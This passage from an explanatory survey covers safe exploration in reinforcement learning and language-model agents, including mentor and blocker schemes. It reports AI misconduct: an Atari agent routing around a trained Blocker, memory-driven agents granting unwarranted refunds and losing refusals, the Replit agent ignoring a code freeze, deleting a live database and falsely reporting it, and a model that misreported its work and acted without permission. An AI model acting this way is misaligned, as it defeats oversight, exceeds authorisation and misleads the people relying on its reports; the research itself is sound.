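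Pessimism can also prevent an agent from learning that something is harmless. Suppose the object in the ten-sample example actually had a reward of +10. An agent that leaves it alone gives up 9 points each time and gathers no evidence about picking it up, so its networks still disagree just as much after 1,000 encounters. Mohammedalamen and colleagues set this problem aside by studying agents that stop learning after training, which they describe as the most common setup. An agent that keeps learning has the same problem here as with the false alarms in the lava rooms.

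One remedy is to give the average some weight. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, found that policies optimised for a percentile are typically too conservative, and proposed balancing the percentile against average performance. In the ten-sample example, an agent that scored each action by a weighted mix of its average and its worst two samples would pick up the object only if the average had more than 87.5% of the weight. Weighting the average recovers some lost reward, but the agent accepts more risk when the pessimistic networks are right.

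Living things face the same conflict. Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025), who study human decision making, describe a tension between learning from few interactions and avoiding damage, which matters most for a creature with only one life. Shen and Dayan (2025) fitted a risk-sensitive model to the behavior of 26 animals that were free to explore a new object. The model reproduced how often and how long the animals investigated it, and their cautious approach with the tail behind. As long as they aren't fatal, short visits let an animal learn about the object without committing to longer ones.

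## Worlds where a mistake cannot be undone: theory and the use of a mentor

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that no mistake is fatal. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, describe this assumption, called ergodicity, as the property that an agent can eventually reach any state from any other by following a suitable policy. If it holds, an algorithm can explore simply by favouring states it has rarely visited. They object that most physical systems would break before such an algorithm had explored to any reasonable extent.

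In an ergodic problem, the starting state and any early decision have only a temporary effect, as Machado teaches in *CMPUT 365*, a course at the University of Alberta. Suppose an agent loses 1,000 points through a mistake and then recovers. Averaged over a million steps, the loss is 0.001 points per step, and this average shrinks the longer the agent runs. Now suppose the agent normally earns 1 point per step and a mistake at step 100 ends its earnings for good. Over the same million steps, it loses 999,900 of a possible million points, and the loss grows the longer it runs.

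Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, write that ergodic environments, such as the cliff grid, contain no real danger because the agent can recover from every mistake. They worry that assuming ergodicity has misled researchers. An algorithm designed for one kind of noise often does only slightly worse under another, but an algorithm designed for environments where every mistake is recoverable may fail catastrophically in one where some are not.

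### Two unmarked doors

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". The agent's first action is to choose one of two doors. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which.

Suppose the good door leads to a reward of 1 per step and the bad door to 0, and the agent picks the left door with probability $p$. If the left door is the bad one, the agent loses $pT$ points on average over the next $T$ steps. If the right door is the bad one, it loses $(1-p)T$. Whatever $p$ is, one of these losses is at least $T/2$. The robot in the earlier two-door example could look through a window, but this agent has to choose without any experience, and what it learns afterwards comes too late to use.

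The doors also show a second, related meaning of ergodicity, which concerns rewards. If 1,000 robots each pick a door at random, they average about 0.5 points per step as a group, but each robot gets either 1 or 0 points per step for the rest of its life. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) connects the two meanings by giving conditions on how states follow one another that are enough to make the group average match one agent's long-run average. An agent that maximises expected return maximises the group average, which is a poor guide to what a single robot will receive.

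Theorists have often avoided the problem of the doors by asking only whether the agent does as well as possible from its current situation, rather than as well as an agent that chose the right door. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent in Hell meets this standard, because all actions there are equally good. The standard is lenient, but meeting it is still dangerous for the agent.

### Why curiosity kills the cat

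Cohen, Catt and Hutter study agents that meet the lenient standard in every computable environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities a program can calculate to any accuracy. These environments include worlds with traps and worlds whose rules change over time. In one of their examples, the agent gets a reward only when it correctly says whether the current step number is prime.

Let $h_t$ be everything that has happened up to step $t$. Let $V^\pi(h_t)$ be the return the agent can expect from there, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $V^*(h_t)$ be the best that any policy could expect from the same point. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment,

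$$V^*(h_t) - V^\pi(h_t) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

An agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over all steps so far goes to zero. Such an agent may keep making large mistakes forever, as long as the share of steps on which it makes them shrinks to zero.

The theorem needs one assumption about the real environment, called No Heaven. It rules out any course of action that brings nearly the maximum reward from some point on. Under this assumption, every event, including the agent's destruction, either happens to a strongly optimal agent or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1.

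The proof shows that the agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose it has pressed a red button five times without benefit. Another possible world matches the real one exactly, except that the sixth press brings the maximum reward forever. If the agent never presses again, its experience is the same in both worlds, and in the second it misses that reward at every opportunity. The second world is computable, so the agent has to become optimal there too. It must press a sixth time, and by the same argument a seventh.

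This works for any sequence of actions that a program can describe, in any recognisable situation that keeps coming up. If some sequence destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$, the agent survives $k$ attempts with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^k$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, that is 37% after 1,000 attempts and 0.005% after 10,000. Singh and colleagues' proof for Sarsa assumed that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, but in this much larger class of environments, that behaviour follows from the guarantee.

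The agent can escape destruction only if it runs out of opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, and compare it to a patient in a mental hospital that does not allow pens. An agent that only plays chess loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself, but an autopilot with the same limit could hardly fly. The result is slightly milder for weakly optimal agents, because the opportunities only have to stop coming up regularly.

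The theorem sets no time by which the destruction must occur, so it could come long after someone has switched the agent off. The theorem also covers only agents that cannot exclude any computable environment in advance. If a designer could tell the agent that no button leads to heaven, the argument for the sixth press would fail. Prior knowledge is therefore one way to avoid the destruction, provided someone has that knowledge.

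Another option is to give up the guarantee. A Bayesian agent, which weighs possible worlds by their probability, may decide that exploring is no longer worthwhile. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent initially sees a 50% chance that action 1 will always give 0. With a discount rate of 0.9, trying action 1 once at the start is worth 0.5875, so the agent should explore. If it tries again at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that action 1 will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, less than the certain 0.5, so the agent should stop, even though it may be wrong about action 1 and will never find out.

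One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, but not being able to settle the question bothered him. Cohen and colleagues suggest that parents solve this problem by keeping a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that the child may break an arm but not a neck.

### Letting a mentor explore

The agent Mentee leaves exploration to a mentor, either a person or an existing policy that the designers trust. Mentee holds beliefs about how the environment works and how the mentor behaves. Most of the time, it takes the action with the highest expected return according to those beliefs. At other times, it lets the mentor act and learns from what happens.

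How often it defers depends on how much it expects to learn. If $w_i$ is the probability it gives to hypothesis $i$ before watching the mentor and $w'_i$ is the probability afterwards, the information gained is

$$\sum_i w'_i \log_2 \frac{w'_i}{w_i}.$$

Suppose Mentee thinks the two doors are equally likely to be safe, and watching the mentor would show which one is. Mentee then expects to gain 1 bit of information. If it were already 99% sure, it would expect to gain only 0.08 bits and would be much less likely to defer. Mentee makes this calculation for periods of mentoring of every length, because some facts about an environment become apparent only after the mentor has acted for many steps in a row.

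Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of deferring goes to zero, and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor. The proof relies on Mentee starting with finite uncertainty. It cannot keep deferring at more than some fixed rate, because it would then gain infinite information. The mentor does not have to be good at the task, since Mentee can combine what it has seen into a better plan.

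They tested an approximate version of Mentee on a grid of 10 by 10 cells. Some cells contained dispensers that usually gave 1 point, and others contained traps that took away 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee scored higher on average than both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred on about 7% of steps. The test was favourable in that all the agents knew from the start what kinds of things a cell could contain.

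Mentee's exploration is safe if the mentor is, but its other actions are not guaranteed to be. When it chooses its own actions, it may generalise badly and enter a trap that the mentor never went near.

### Assuming the worst about anything new

Two related agents extend the caution to the steps they take themselves. The agent in Cohen and Hutter's (2020) *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover a fraction $\beta$ of its belief. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case among those models. Unlike Mohammedalamen and colleagues' agent, it can be uncertain about how the world works as well as about rewards.

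The pessimistic agent defers to the mentor when the mentor might do much better than the agent's own worst case, or when every option has a worst-case value of zero. Like Mentee, it defers less and less often and eventually does at least as well as the mentor.

It also has a safety guarantee, which covers events that nobody has listed. Let $E$ be some event that has never happened, such as a reactor overheating. Among the agent's models is a "doomed" copy of the true one, which makes the same predictions until $E$ happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. No observation can count against the doomed model more than against the true one while $E$ has not happened. If $\beta$ is high enough, the doomed model stays among those the agent considers, so any action that causes $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent will choose something else or defer to the mentor. The probability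 that it ever causes $E$ before the mentor does is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w}$$

where $w$ is the probability that the agent gives to the true model at the start, and $c_E$ is the doomed model's probability as a fraction of that.

Suppose $w$ and $c_E$ are both 0.001. To keep the probability of causing $E$ below 1%, the designer needs to set $\beta$ to 99.999999%. Cohen and Hutter note that letting the mentor choose every action for a period before the agent takes over can raise $w$. If $w$ rises to 0.9, a $\beta$ of about 99.999% is enough, so the agent can be far less pessimistic and just as safe.

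The pessimistic agent does more than imitate its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, one of which earns twice as much as the other. The agent picks the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. Neither action is new, so its pessimism does not lead it to avoid the better one.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar effect in a simpler way. All real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's beliefs allow for rewards as low as $-L$, where $L$ is a large number. The agent maximises its ordinary expected return, so after a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value falls to −1 or below.

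Let $p$ be the probability that the rewards will be $-L$ from now on. The agent's predicted value is then at most $1 - (L+1)p$, so when $L$ is large, even a small $p$ is enough for the mentor to take over. With $L = 999$, this happens as soon as $p$ reaches 0.2%.

The agent has to give new situations a higher $p$ than familiar ones. Ebtekar and Cohen measure novelty by "stopping complexity", the length of the shortest program that could read the agent's history step by step and halt at the current step. "Halt the first time the red valve opens" is a short program, so the first opening is very novel. The 4,817th opening is less novel because its program has to include the number. The agent gives more weight to worlds with shorter descriptions, so it assigns a fairly high probability to a world in which everything goes wrong the first time the valve opens. By the same measure, the millionth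 step is somewhat novel because a million is a round number, even if nothing unusual is happening.

They prove that if $L$ is large enough, the agent's own policy never causes an event with a short description until a mentor has caused it. $L$ has to be about 1,000 times larger for each extra 10 bits in the description. The agent can be responsible for the $n$th occurrence of the event only if $n \log_2^2(n+1)$ is greater than $L$ divided by a number that doubles with each bit of the description. If that ratio is 100, mentors must cause at least the first nine occurrences.

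| | Pessimistic agent (2020) | Golden Handcuffs (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| How it judges a plan | Worst case among its most probable models | Average over all models, including some with rewards of $-L$ |
| When a mentor acts | When the mentor might do much better, or every worst case is zero | When predicted value is −1 or less, and at random times |
| Performance | Eventually at least matches one mentor, at an unknown rate | Competes with the best of several mentors on all but roughly $T^{2/3}$ of $T$ steps |
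| New events | Very probably left to the mentor | Always left to a mentor, if $L$ is large enough |

The known rate is an advance, but the numbers are discouraging. At step $t$, the agent starts a random stretch of mentor control with probability $t^{-1/3}$, and each stretch lasts $\ln t / (6(1-\gamma))$ steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, mentors would be acting about 70% of the time around the millionth step and about 4% of the time around the trillionth. A larger $L$ makes the agent safer but weakens the performance guarantee. With $L = 999$, the bound allows the worst possible performance until about step $2 \times 10^{20}$. A working system might do much better than these worst-case figures, but nobody can run the agent as defined, because its beliefs are not computable. Cohen and Hutter's agent is tractable only with very simple sets of models.

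Neither agent distinguishes good novelty from bad. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent may be unable to achieve outcomes beyond the mentors' abilities. Safety also depends on the mentors behaving well in situations that the agent's earlier actions created. The agent might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor may be unable to prevent this.

### When an answer carries over to similar states

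Other researchers avoid the enormous sets of possible worlds by assuming that similar states call for similar actions. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent whose only task is to avoid catastrophe. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the probability that the agent gets through a step safely after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The product of these probabilities over all steps is the agent's chance of surviving the whole run. The agent never sees the probabilities and learns only by asking a mentor what to do.

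Their main assumption is called local generalisation. If $\pi^m(s)$ is the mentor's action in state $s$, then for any two states

$$|\mu(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu(s,\pi^m(s'))| \le K\,\lVert s-s'\rVert$$

where the right-hand side is the distance between the states multiplied by a constant $K$. Using the mentor's answer from $s'$ in state $s$ therefore adds only a small risk if the two are close. In an example from the 2025 paper, a doctor has told the agent how to treat a patient with a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, and the next patient has a 3.1 mm spot. If $K$ is 0.01 per millimetre, reusing the answer adds at most 0.1 percentage points of risk.

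If the danger jumps at exactly 3 mm, the assumption fails when spots are described by size alone. Plaut and colleagues respond that a better description would treat the two spots as dissimilar. That is reasonable, but it requires someone or something to have already learned which differences matter, just as the lava agent needed a separate feature for lava behind glass.

Local generalisation is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent that asks about only a vanishing share of states is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor would never cause one. Suppose the possible states form a line with 10,000 sections, each with its own safe action, and the agent asks 1,000 questions during a million steps. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and half its guesses are wrong. With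 $K = 1$ and a line of length 1, each wrong guess adds an average risk of 0.0025%, but after 450,000 wrong guesses the agent has about a 0.001% chance of having survived.

The agent therefore also needs to know that the mentor's policy belongs to some family simple enough to learn in an ordinary problem, where mistakes are harmless. In the version from the 2025 paper, each step runs as follows:

1. The agent uses the answers it has collected to predict what the mentor would do.
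2. It looks for the nearest stored state in which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If that state is too far away, it asks the mentor, follows the answer and stores it.
4. Otherwise, it takes the predicted action. Occasionally it asks anyway, to improve its predictions.

The agent makes few mistakes because it learns to predict the mentor, and each mistake adds little risk because the agent asks about unfamiliar states and acts alone only near a state where the mentor approved the same action. In a run of $T = 10^8$ steps with states described by a single number, ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about $T^{1/4} = 100$ mistakes, each adding a risk of at most $T^{-1/2} = 0.0001$. The total added risk is therefore at most about 1%. The agent asks about $T^{3/4}$ questions, or one every 100 steps. Both the total added risk and the share of steps with a question shrink as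 the planned run gets longer.

The 2025 paper extends the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in environments with irreversible actions. The agent's average reward per step approaches the mentor's, while the agent still asks for help less and less often. Earlier guarantees of this kind covered only environments with a finite number of states, where an agent could eventually ask about every state. In the example of the two doors, the agent has no stored answers, so it asks the mentor.

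The bound on questions rises steeply as states take more numbers to describe. With $n$ numbers per state, it grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. The table again leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Numbers describing a state | Share of steps with a question, in a run of a million | Length of run needed to bring the share down to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | $10^8$ steps |
| 2 | 10% | $10^{12}$ steps |
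| 10 | 53% | $10^{44}$ steps |

A camera image contains many thousands of numbers, so the bound allows a robot to ask the mentor a question at practically every step. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest starting the agent with recorded data so that it need not ask about every region. The agent must also measure distances between states perfectly, which amounts to detecting unfamiliar situations perfectly. The ensembles that missed most of the newborns in intensive care fell far short of that.

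### Four and a half hours of watching Atari

Few experiments have measured how much of a person's time such help takes. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained an agent on three Atari games, slowed down so that a person could keep up. For the first 4.5 hours, the person looked at every frame and blocked any action that was about to cause a catastrophe. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate those decisions, and it replaced the person for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training.

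In Pong, the chosen catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it was the agent shooting its own barriers. With oversight from the person and then the Blocker, the agents never caused either catastrophe and still learned to play well. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

An agent that received large penalties but was never blocked also kept causing catastrophes. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a forbidden move swung between one in a billion and 30%. The forbidden attempts stopped only when the researchers froze the network and had it always take its most probable action, which points to the forgetting that Lipton and colleagues had described. The Blocker was a separate network that had finished training, so it could not forget in this way. It also worked on other Pong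 agents, including one that had been rewarded for causing the catastrophe.

The method failed in Road Runner, where the agent must not lose a life on the first level. An agent that dies at the right moment can replay part of that level and earn more points than it would on the harder second level. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the Coyote to kill it, in a position that looked unlike the Blocker's training examples. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

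The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training frames and trained the Blocker again. Deaths fell to one per 10,000 frames, compared with one per 200 without oversight, a 50-fold reduction that still did not eliminate them. An agent that keeps learning under a fixed Blocker is in effect searching for the Blocker's mistakes, and it will learn to exploit any that increase its reward.

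Saunders and colleagues also worked out what the help costs. The time a person needs is

$$C = t \times \rho \times N$$

where $t$ is the time per observation, $N$ is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples, and $\rho$ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which comes to about 4.4 hours. The agent was a beginner and tried something forbidden every couple of minutes. Once it had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. If it had been that careful from the start, the person would have needed 110 days to collect the same 120 examples. Previous experience makes an agent safer, but it also makes the remaining dangers slower and more expensive to teach.

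In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent of that time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge, and a person would have needed at least a year to watch them. The three games in the experiment were also easy to supervise, because the person could prevent each catastrophe just before it happened. In CoinRun, by contrast, the person would have had to block a bad jump before the agent left the ground.

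A blocker has to recognise a dangerous action when the agent proposes it, while a mentor only has to act safely. Cohen and colleagues compare blocking to keyhole surgery because it interferes little with an otherwise successful agent, and they prefer it when the person can be trusted to spot the danger. They doubt that people can reliably do so in complex environments. A pilot may never carry out a disastrous sequence of commands because it is too strange to occur to her, and for the same reason she may not recognise it when an agent begins it.

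To save the person's time, Saunders and colleagues suggest letting them take a break while the agent stays in familiar territory and calling them back when it is about to enter a new room. The program that makes the call must then never miss a new kind of danger.

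## Language-model agents that learn from their own actions

Unlike the earlier agents, a language-model agent starts out already trained on a huge amount of text by people who have met dangers and described them. A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text, and pretraining is the stage in which it learns this from human writing. The model becomes an agent when a program carries out the actions it writes, such as a search, a click or a command, and returns the results to it as text.

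The lava agent had to fall into lava to learn about it, but a language model may know from reading that a command deletes files, even if it has never run the command. The model doesn't always act on that knowledge. If it then learns from its own actions, it can also pick up habits that conflict with what it has read.

### States, actions and rewards made of text

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the usual reinforcement learning terms to language-model agents. The state is whatever the agent can see, such as a web page, a tool's output or a written description of a room. An action is a click, a tool call or a written reply. The policy is the language model, which gives each possible action a probability. Experience is a record of a state, the action the agent took there and the state that followed.

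Rewards are harder to define because many of these agents' environments don't provide any. When an agent submits a web form, the site may show a confirmation page without indicating whether each entry was right. In a task with many steps, the outcome comes late, and it may not be clear which step caused it.

In one of Zhang and colleagues' training examples, the agent has to move a log file into an archive folder and has 18 file commands, including `rm`, which deletes files. The recorded results describe `rm` in the same words as harmless commands such as `sort`, as no help with the task. But when the model explained why moving the file was the right choice, it added that `rm` would remove the file, which the user does not want. It probably knew this from pretraining.

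Silver and Sutton point out in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that strong prior knowledge from human data has reduced language models' reliance on exploration. But this knowledge does not make them competent agents. Before any further training, the largest of Zhang and colleagues' three main models completed 25% of the household tasks and none of the shopping tasks. Pretraining gives the agent a starting policy, as the simulator did for the race car, but does not ensure that the policy is cautious.

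### Trying the actions an expert did not take

Most language agents learn by imitating recordings of experts. For each recorded state $s_i$ and expert action $a_i$, training raises the probability that the policy $\pi$ gives to that action, by minimising

$$L_{\text{imitation}} = -\sum_i \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

An expert action with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to this sum, while one with a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.11.

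Imitation works less well once the agent leaves the expert's path. An agent that makes a wrong move in 2% of steps has a 45% chance of making at least one in a 30-step task. It may then be in a state that no recording covers. It has also never seen what follows a wrong action, so it hasn't practiced recovering.

Zhang and colleagues let the agent try actions other than the expert's during training. At each recorded state, the program collects several alternatives, either proposed by the model or drawn at random from the permitted actions. It carries out each one and records the result, such as an error message or a new page. The model then learns from these results in one of two ways.

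The first is implicit world modelling, in which the model learns to predict the state $s_i^j$ that follows each alternative action $a_i^j$:

$$L_{\text{prediction}} = -\sum_{i,j} \log p(s_i^j \mid s_i, a_i^j)$$

Afterwards, the model trains on the expert's actions as usual. Because the same network predicts results and chooses actions, what it learns about how a website responds can affect what it does there. In the household tasks, the model learned to predict the results of the expert's action and eight alternatives at each of 21,031 expert steps, for a total of 189,279 results.

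The second method is self-reflection. The model sees the results of the expert's action and of the alternatives, and writes an explanation $c_i^j$ of why the expert's action was better. It then learns to produce the explanation followed by the expert's action:

$$L_{\text{reflection}} = -\sum_{i,j} \log p(c_i^j, a_i \mid s_i)$$

Suppose a user wants a shirt for under $20. The expert clicks on a blue one for $15, and the model tries a red one for $30. The explanation is that the red shirt is over budget. Checking prices against the budget also helps with products that never appeared in training.

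The model doesn't decide which action was better, because its instructions identify the expert's. It would therefore also be asked to justify a careless expert's choices. Some of the shopping recordings contained poor choices, so for this method the researchers kept only tasks that took fewer than 15 steps. A careless shopper could still finish within that limit.

### Gains on familiar and unseen tasks

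The main tests used three fairly small models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, in eight environments. The table shows the 8-billion-weight model's success rates in percent, except for search, where the score measures how closely the model's answers match the correct ones.

| Environment | Before training | Imitation | Predicting results | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 25.0 | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
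| Science experiments (ScienceWorld) | 3.1 | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| Planning trips (TravelPlanner) | 0.0 | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| Using software tools (BFCLv3) | 6.7 | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Customer service (Tau-Bench) | 6.0 | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| Searching for answers (SearchQA) | 21.0 | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 0.0 | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| Using websites (WebArena-Lite) | 0.6 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

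Both methods beat imitation for all three models in every environment, with the same number of training steps. Self-reflection helped most when a plan had to satisfy several conditions, as in planning a trip.

Three of the environments also had tasks of a kind absent from training:

| Unseen tasks | Before training | Imitation | Predicting results | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 18.8 | 63.3 | 78.1 | 72.7 |
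| Using software tools | 6.2 | 6.7 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| Searching for answers | 37.0 | 47.4 | 49.6 | 50.7 |

The household tasks give the best evidence that the agent's own experience carries over. On unseen tasks, the imitating agent's success rate fell by 17 points, while that of the agent trained to predict results fell by only 8. Zhang and colleagues found that prediction helps most where the environment responds consistently, as when a drawer opens the same way in an unfamiliar house. With software tools, where the unseen tasks withheld functions or information, the agent gained almost nothing from learning to predict results.

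Seeing the results of actions seems to matter more than having explanations. When the researchers trained the model on explanations that ignored alternative actions and their results, its success rate in the shop fell to 25.0%, far below the rate with plain imitation. They suggest that such explanations may contain invented facts.

Early experience also improved later reinforcement learning in environments that provide rewards. In the shop, the 8-billion-weight model reached a success rate of 0.8% when reinforcement learning started from the pretrained model. Training it first by imitation raised this to 80.5%, by self-reflection to 89.8%, and by predicting results to 91.4%.

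### Buying headphones to see what happens

All these results measure whether the agent succeeds at its task, rather than whether it acts safely. An agent that fails to find the right headphones and one that orders the wrong pair both count as failures, although only the second has spent the user's money.

The closest thing to a safety test is a set of software tasks in which the function the agent needs is missing at first. A careful agent should recognise that it can't yet do what the user wants. The 8-billion-parameter model succeeded in 8.0% of these tasks before training, 1.3% after imitation, 4.0% after learning to predict results and 0% after self-reflection. The two smaller models each improved with one of the new methods, and all the scores are so low that a few tasks could explain the differences. Still, an agent can get better at completing tasks without getting better at recognising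 when it shouldn't proceed.

Gathering experience this way is also risky outside a simulator. In one shopping example, the user wants blue wireless headphones for under $130. The expert selects the colour, but one of the alternative actions is to click "Buy Now", which leads to a page thanking the user for the purchase. The purchase costs nothing in the simulated shop. Training there used about 107,000 alternative actions. If one in a hundred had placed an order on a real site, the agent would have made more than 1,000 unwanted purchases.

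Trying several actions from the same state also requires a way to return to that state. An agent can restart a simulator, but it can't fully undo an order placed with a real shop. Zhang and colleagues note that most real-world environments for language agents lack reliable simulators and standard ways to reset. Their method works without rewards, but the agent still needs an environment where its mistakes do no harm.

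### When remembered success does harm

Some agents keep learning after training by storing notes about past tasks and reading them before new ones. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found in *Your Agent May Misevolve* that this can make an agent less safe even though its weights never change.

In one experiment, a coding agent built on a large model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through a collection of software problems three times and summarised the strategies it had used. It then received 160 requests to write malicious code. It refused all but one (99.4%) without the summaries, but only 87 (54.4%) with them in its input. The share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

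The notes came from ordinary programming work. The comparison doesn't show whether particular strategies caused the change or whether any long text about solving coding problems would have had a similar effect. In either case, the model's training to refuse did not protect it from a change in its input.

A second experiment shows more clearly how a remembered success can lead to harm. Suppose a customer-service agent's memory contains two refunds, each rated five stars, and three explanations of a delay, each rated three stars. A new customer only wants to know when a parcel will arrive. If the agent copies its best-rated response, it offers a refund. The customer gives five stars, and the agent stores the refund as another success. After ten such customers, 12 of its 15 memories are refunds.

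The ratings are accurate, because the customers were pleased, but the memory doesn't record whether the shop owed anyone a refund or how much the refunds cost it. Like the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin, this agent has learned to pursue something that coincided with success instead of the goal its designers intended.

Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases of this kind in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each included a history of actions and feedback, followed by a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose actions that matched past successes but harmed the user or the business. In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Without the histories, none of the models chose such actions.

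These cases were meant to expose the problem, so 60% is not an estimate of how often it happens in practice. The researchers also simulated 100 rounds of customer service, with ten test requests after every ten rounds. The agent's safety stayed stable until round 60, then collapsed shortly after the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. The test was small, but it suggests that a single rewarded mistake can change an agent's behaviour.

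Agents can also store a past success as a program and reuse it. In another example, an agent wrote a tool to find personal details in customer data, such as names and phone numbers. It later used the same tool on medical records, where it missed ages and postcodes that could identify patients. The tool had worked as intended on the customer data, but the medical records required a different definition of private information.

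Retraining an agent on its own experience can also make it less safe. One computer-using agent avoided phishing websites at first, but lost this caution after training on tasks chosen to address its recent failures. Shao and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting of risk awareness, the same kind of forgetting that made the Atari agents repeat their accidents.

Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently helped somewhat. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. In the 40 cases, the average rate of unsafe answers fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. The models are from 2025, and newer ones may respond differently, but the cause is not specific to any model. The memories record what earned good feedback, and they can leave out the people who were harmed.

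### The deleted database

In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, deleted a company's live database. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, had spent nine days building an app around a database of business contacts. He had then ordered a code freeze, telling the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025).

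SFist (2025) reports that the agent also ignored an instruction to show every proposed change before making it. Afterwards it produced false reports and claimed that nobody could recover the data. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it called its action a "catastrophic failure of judgment". The AI Incident Database's *Replit* page also lists fabricated test results and fake data.

The deletion was reversible, although the agent told Lemkin that it wasn't, and he seems to have believed that it was permanent. The Stack found that Replit's documentation already described how to return an app, including its database, to an earlier version. Replit recovered the data, according to a press account reposted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

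The model later described the deletion as a catastrophe, so it probably didn't lack the general knowledge that deleting live data is bad. Its explanation isn't reliable evidence of the cause, since a language model can write a plausible account without access to why it acted. More practice, in simulated projects with code freezes, might have made such a deletion less likely. But even if only one session in 100,000 ended in a deletion, a million sessions would produce about ten.

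Restricting the agent's permissions would have been more dependable than the freeze, which was only an instruction and left the agent with the access it needed to delete the data. If the agent had been able to change only a copy, or if the platform had required Lemkin's approval for any command that altered the live database, the same choice by the model would have done no damage. These limits also work in situations the agent has never encountered. The drawback is that someone has to approve legitimate changes, and a person who approves hundreds a day may stop reading them.

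Backups would not have prevented the deletion, but they would have let people undo it, provided the agent couldn't delete the backups too. They can't undo a leaked password or an email sent to the wrong person. For this incident, the best protection would have been restricted access, with backups in case the restrictions failed. Shao and colleagues recommend a similar combination for agents that keep learning, including isolated places to run code, human approval for high-stakes operations and a tested way to restore an earlier version. They call such measures necessary but not sufficient.

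### Similar faults in a stronger model

Greater capability had not removed these faults by 2026. In September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help, but worse than its predecessor in two areas of safety. It wasn't always honest about what it had done. It also went ahead without asking for permission, and at times used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

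OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The same combination of unauthorised action and a false account of it had made the Replit incident worse. These reports don't establish how often the model misbehaved or which part of its training was responsible, so they are not evidence that learning from experience caused the problem. The faults did come to light before the model reached the public, which shows that testing can catch such problems before release.

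### Can continual learning correct its own mistakes?

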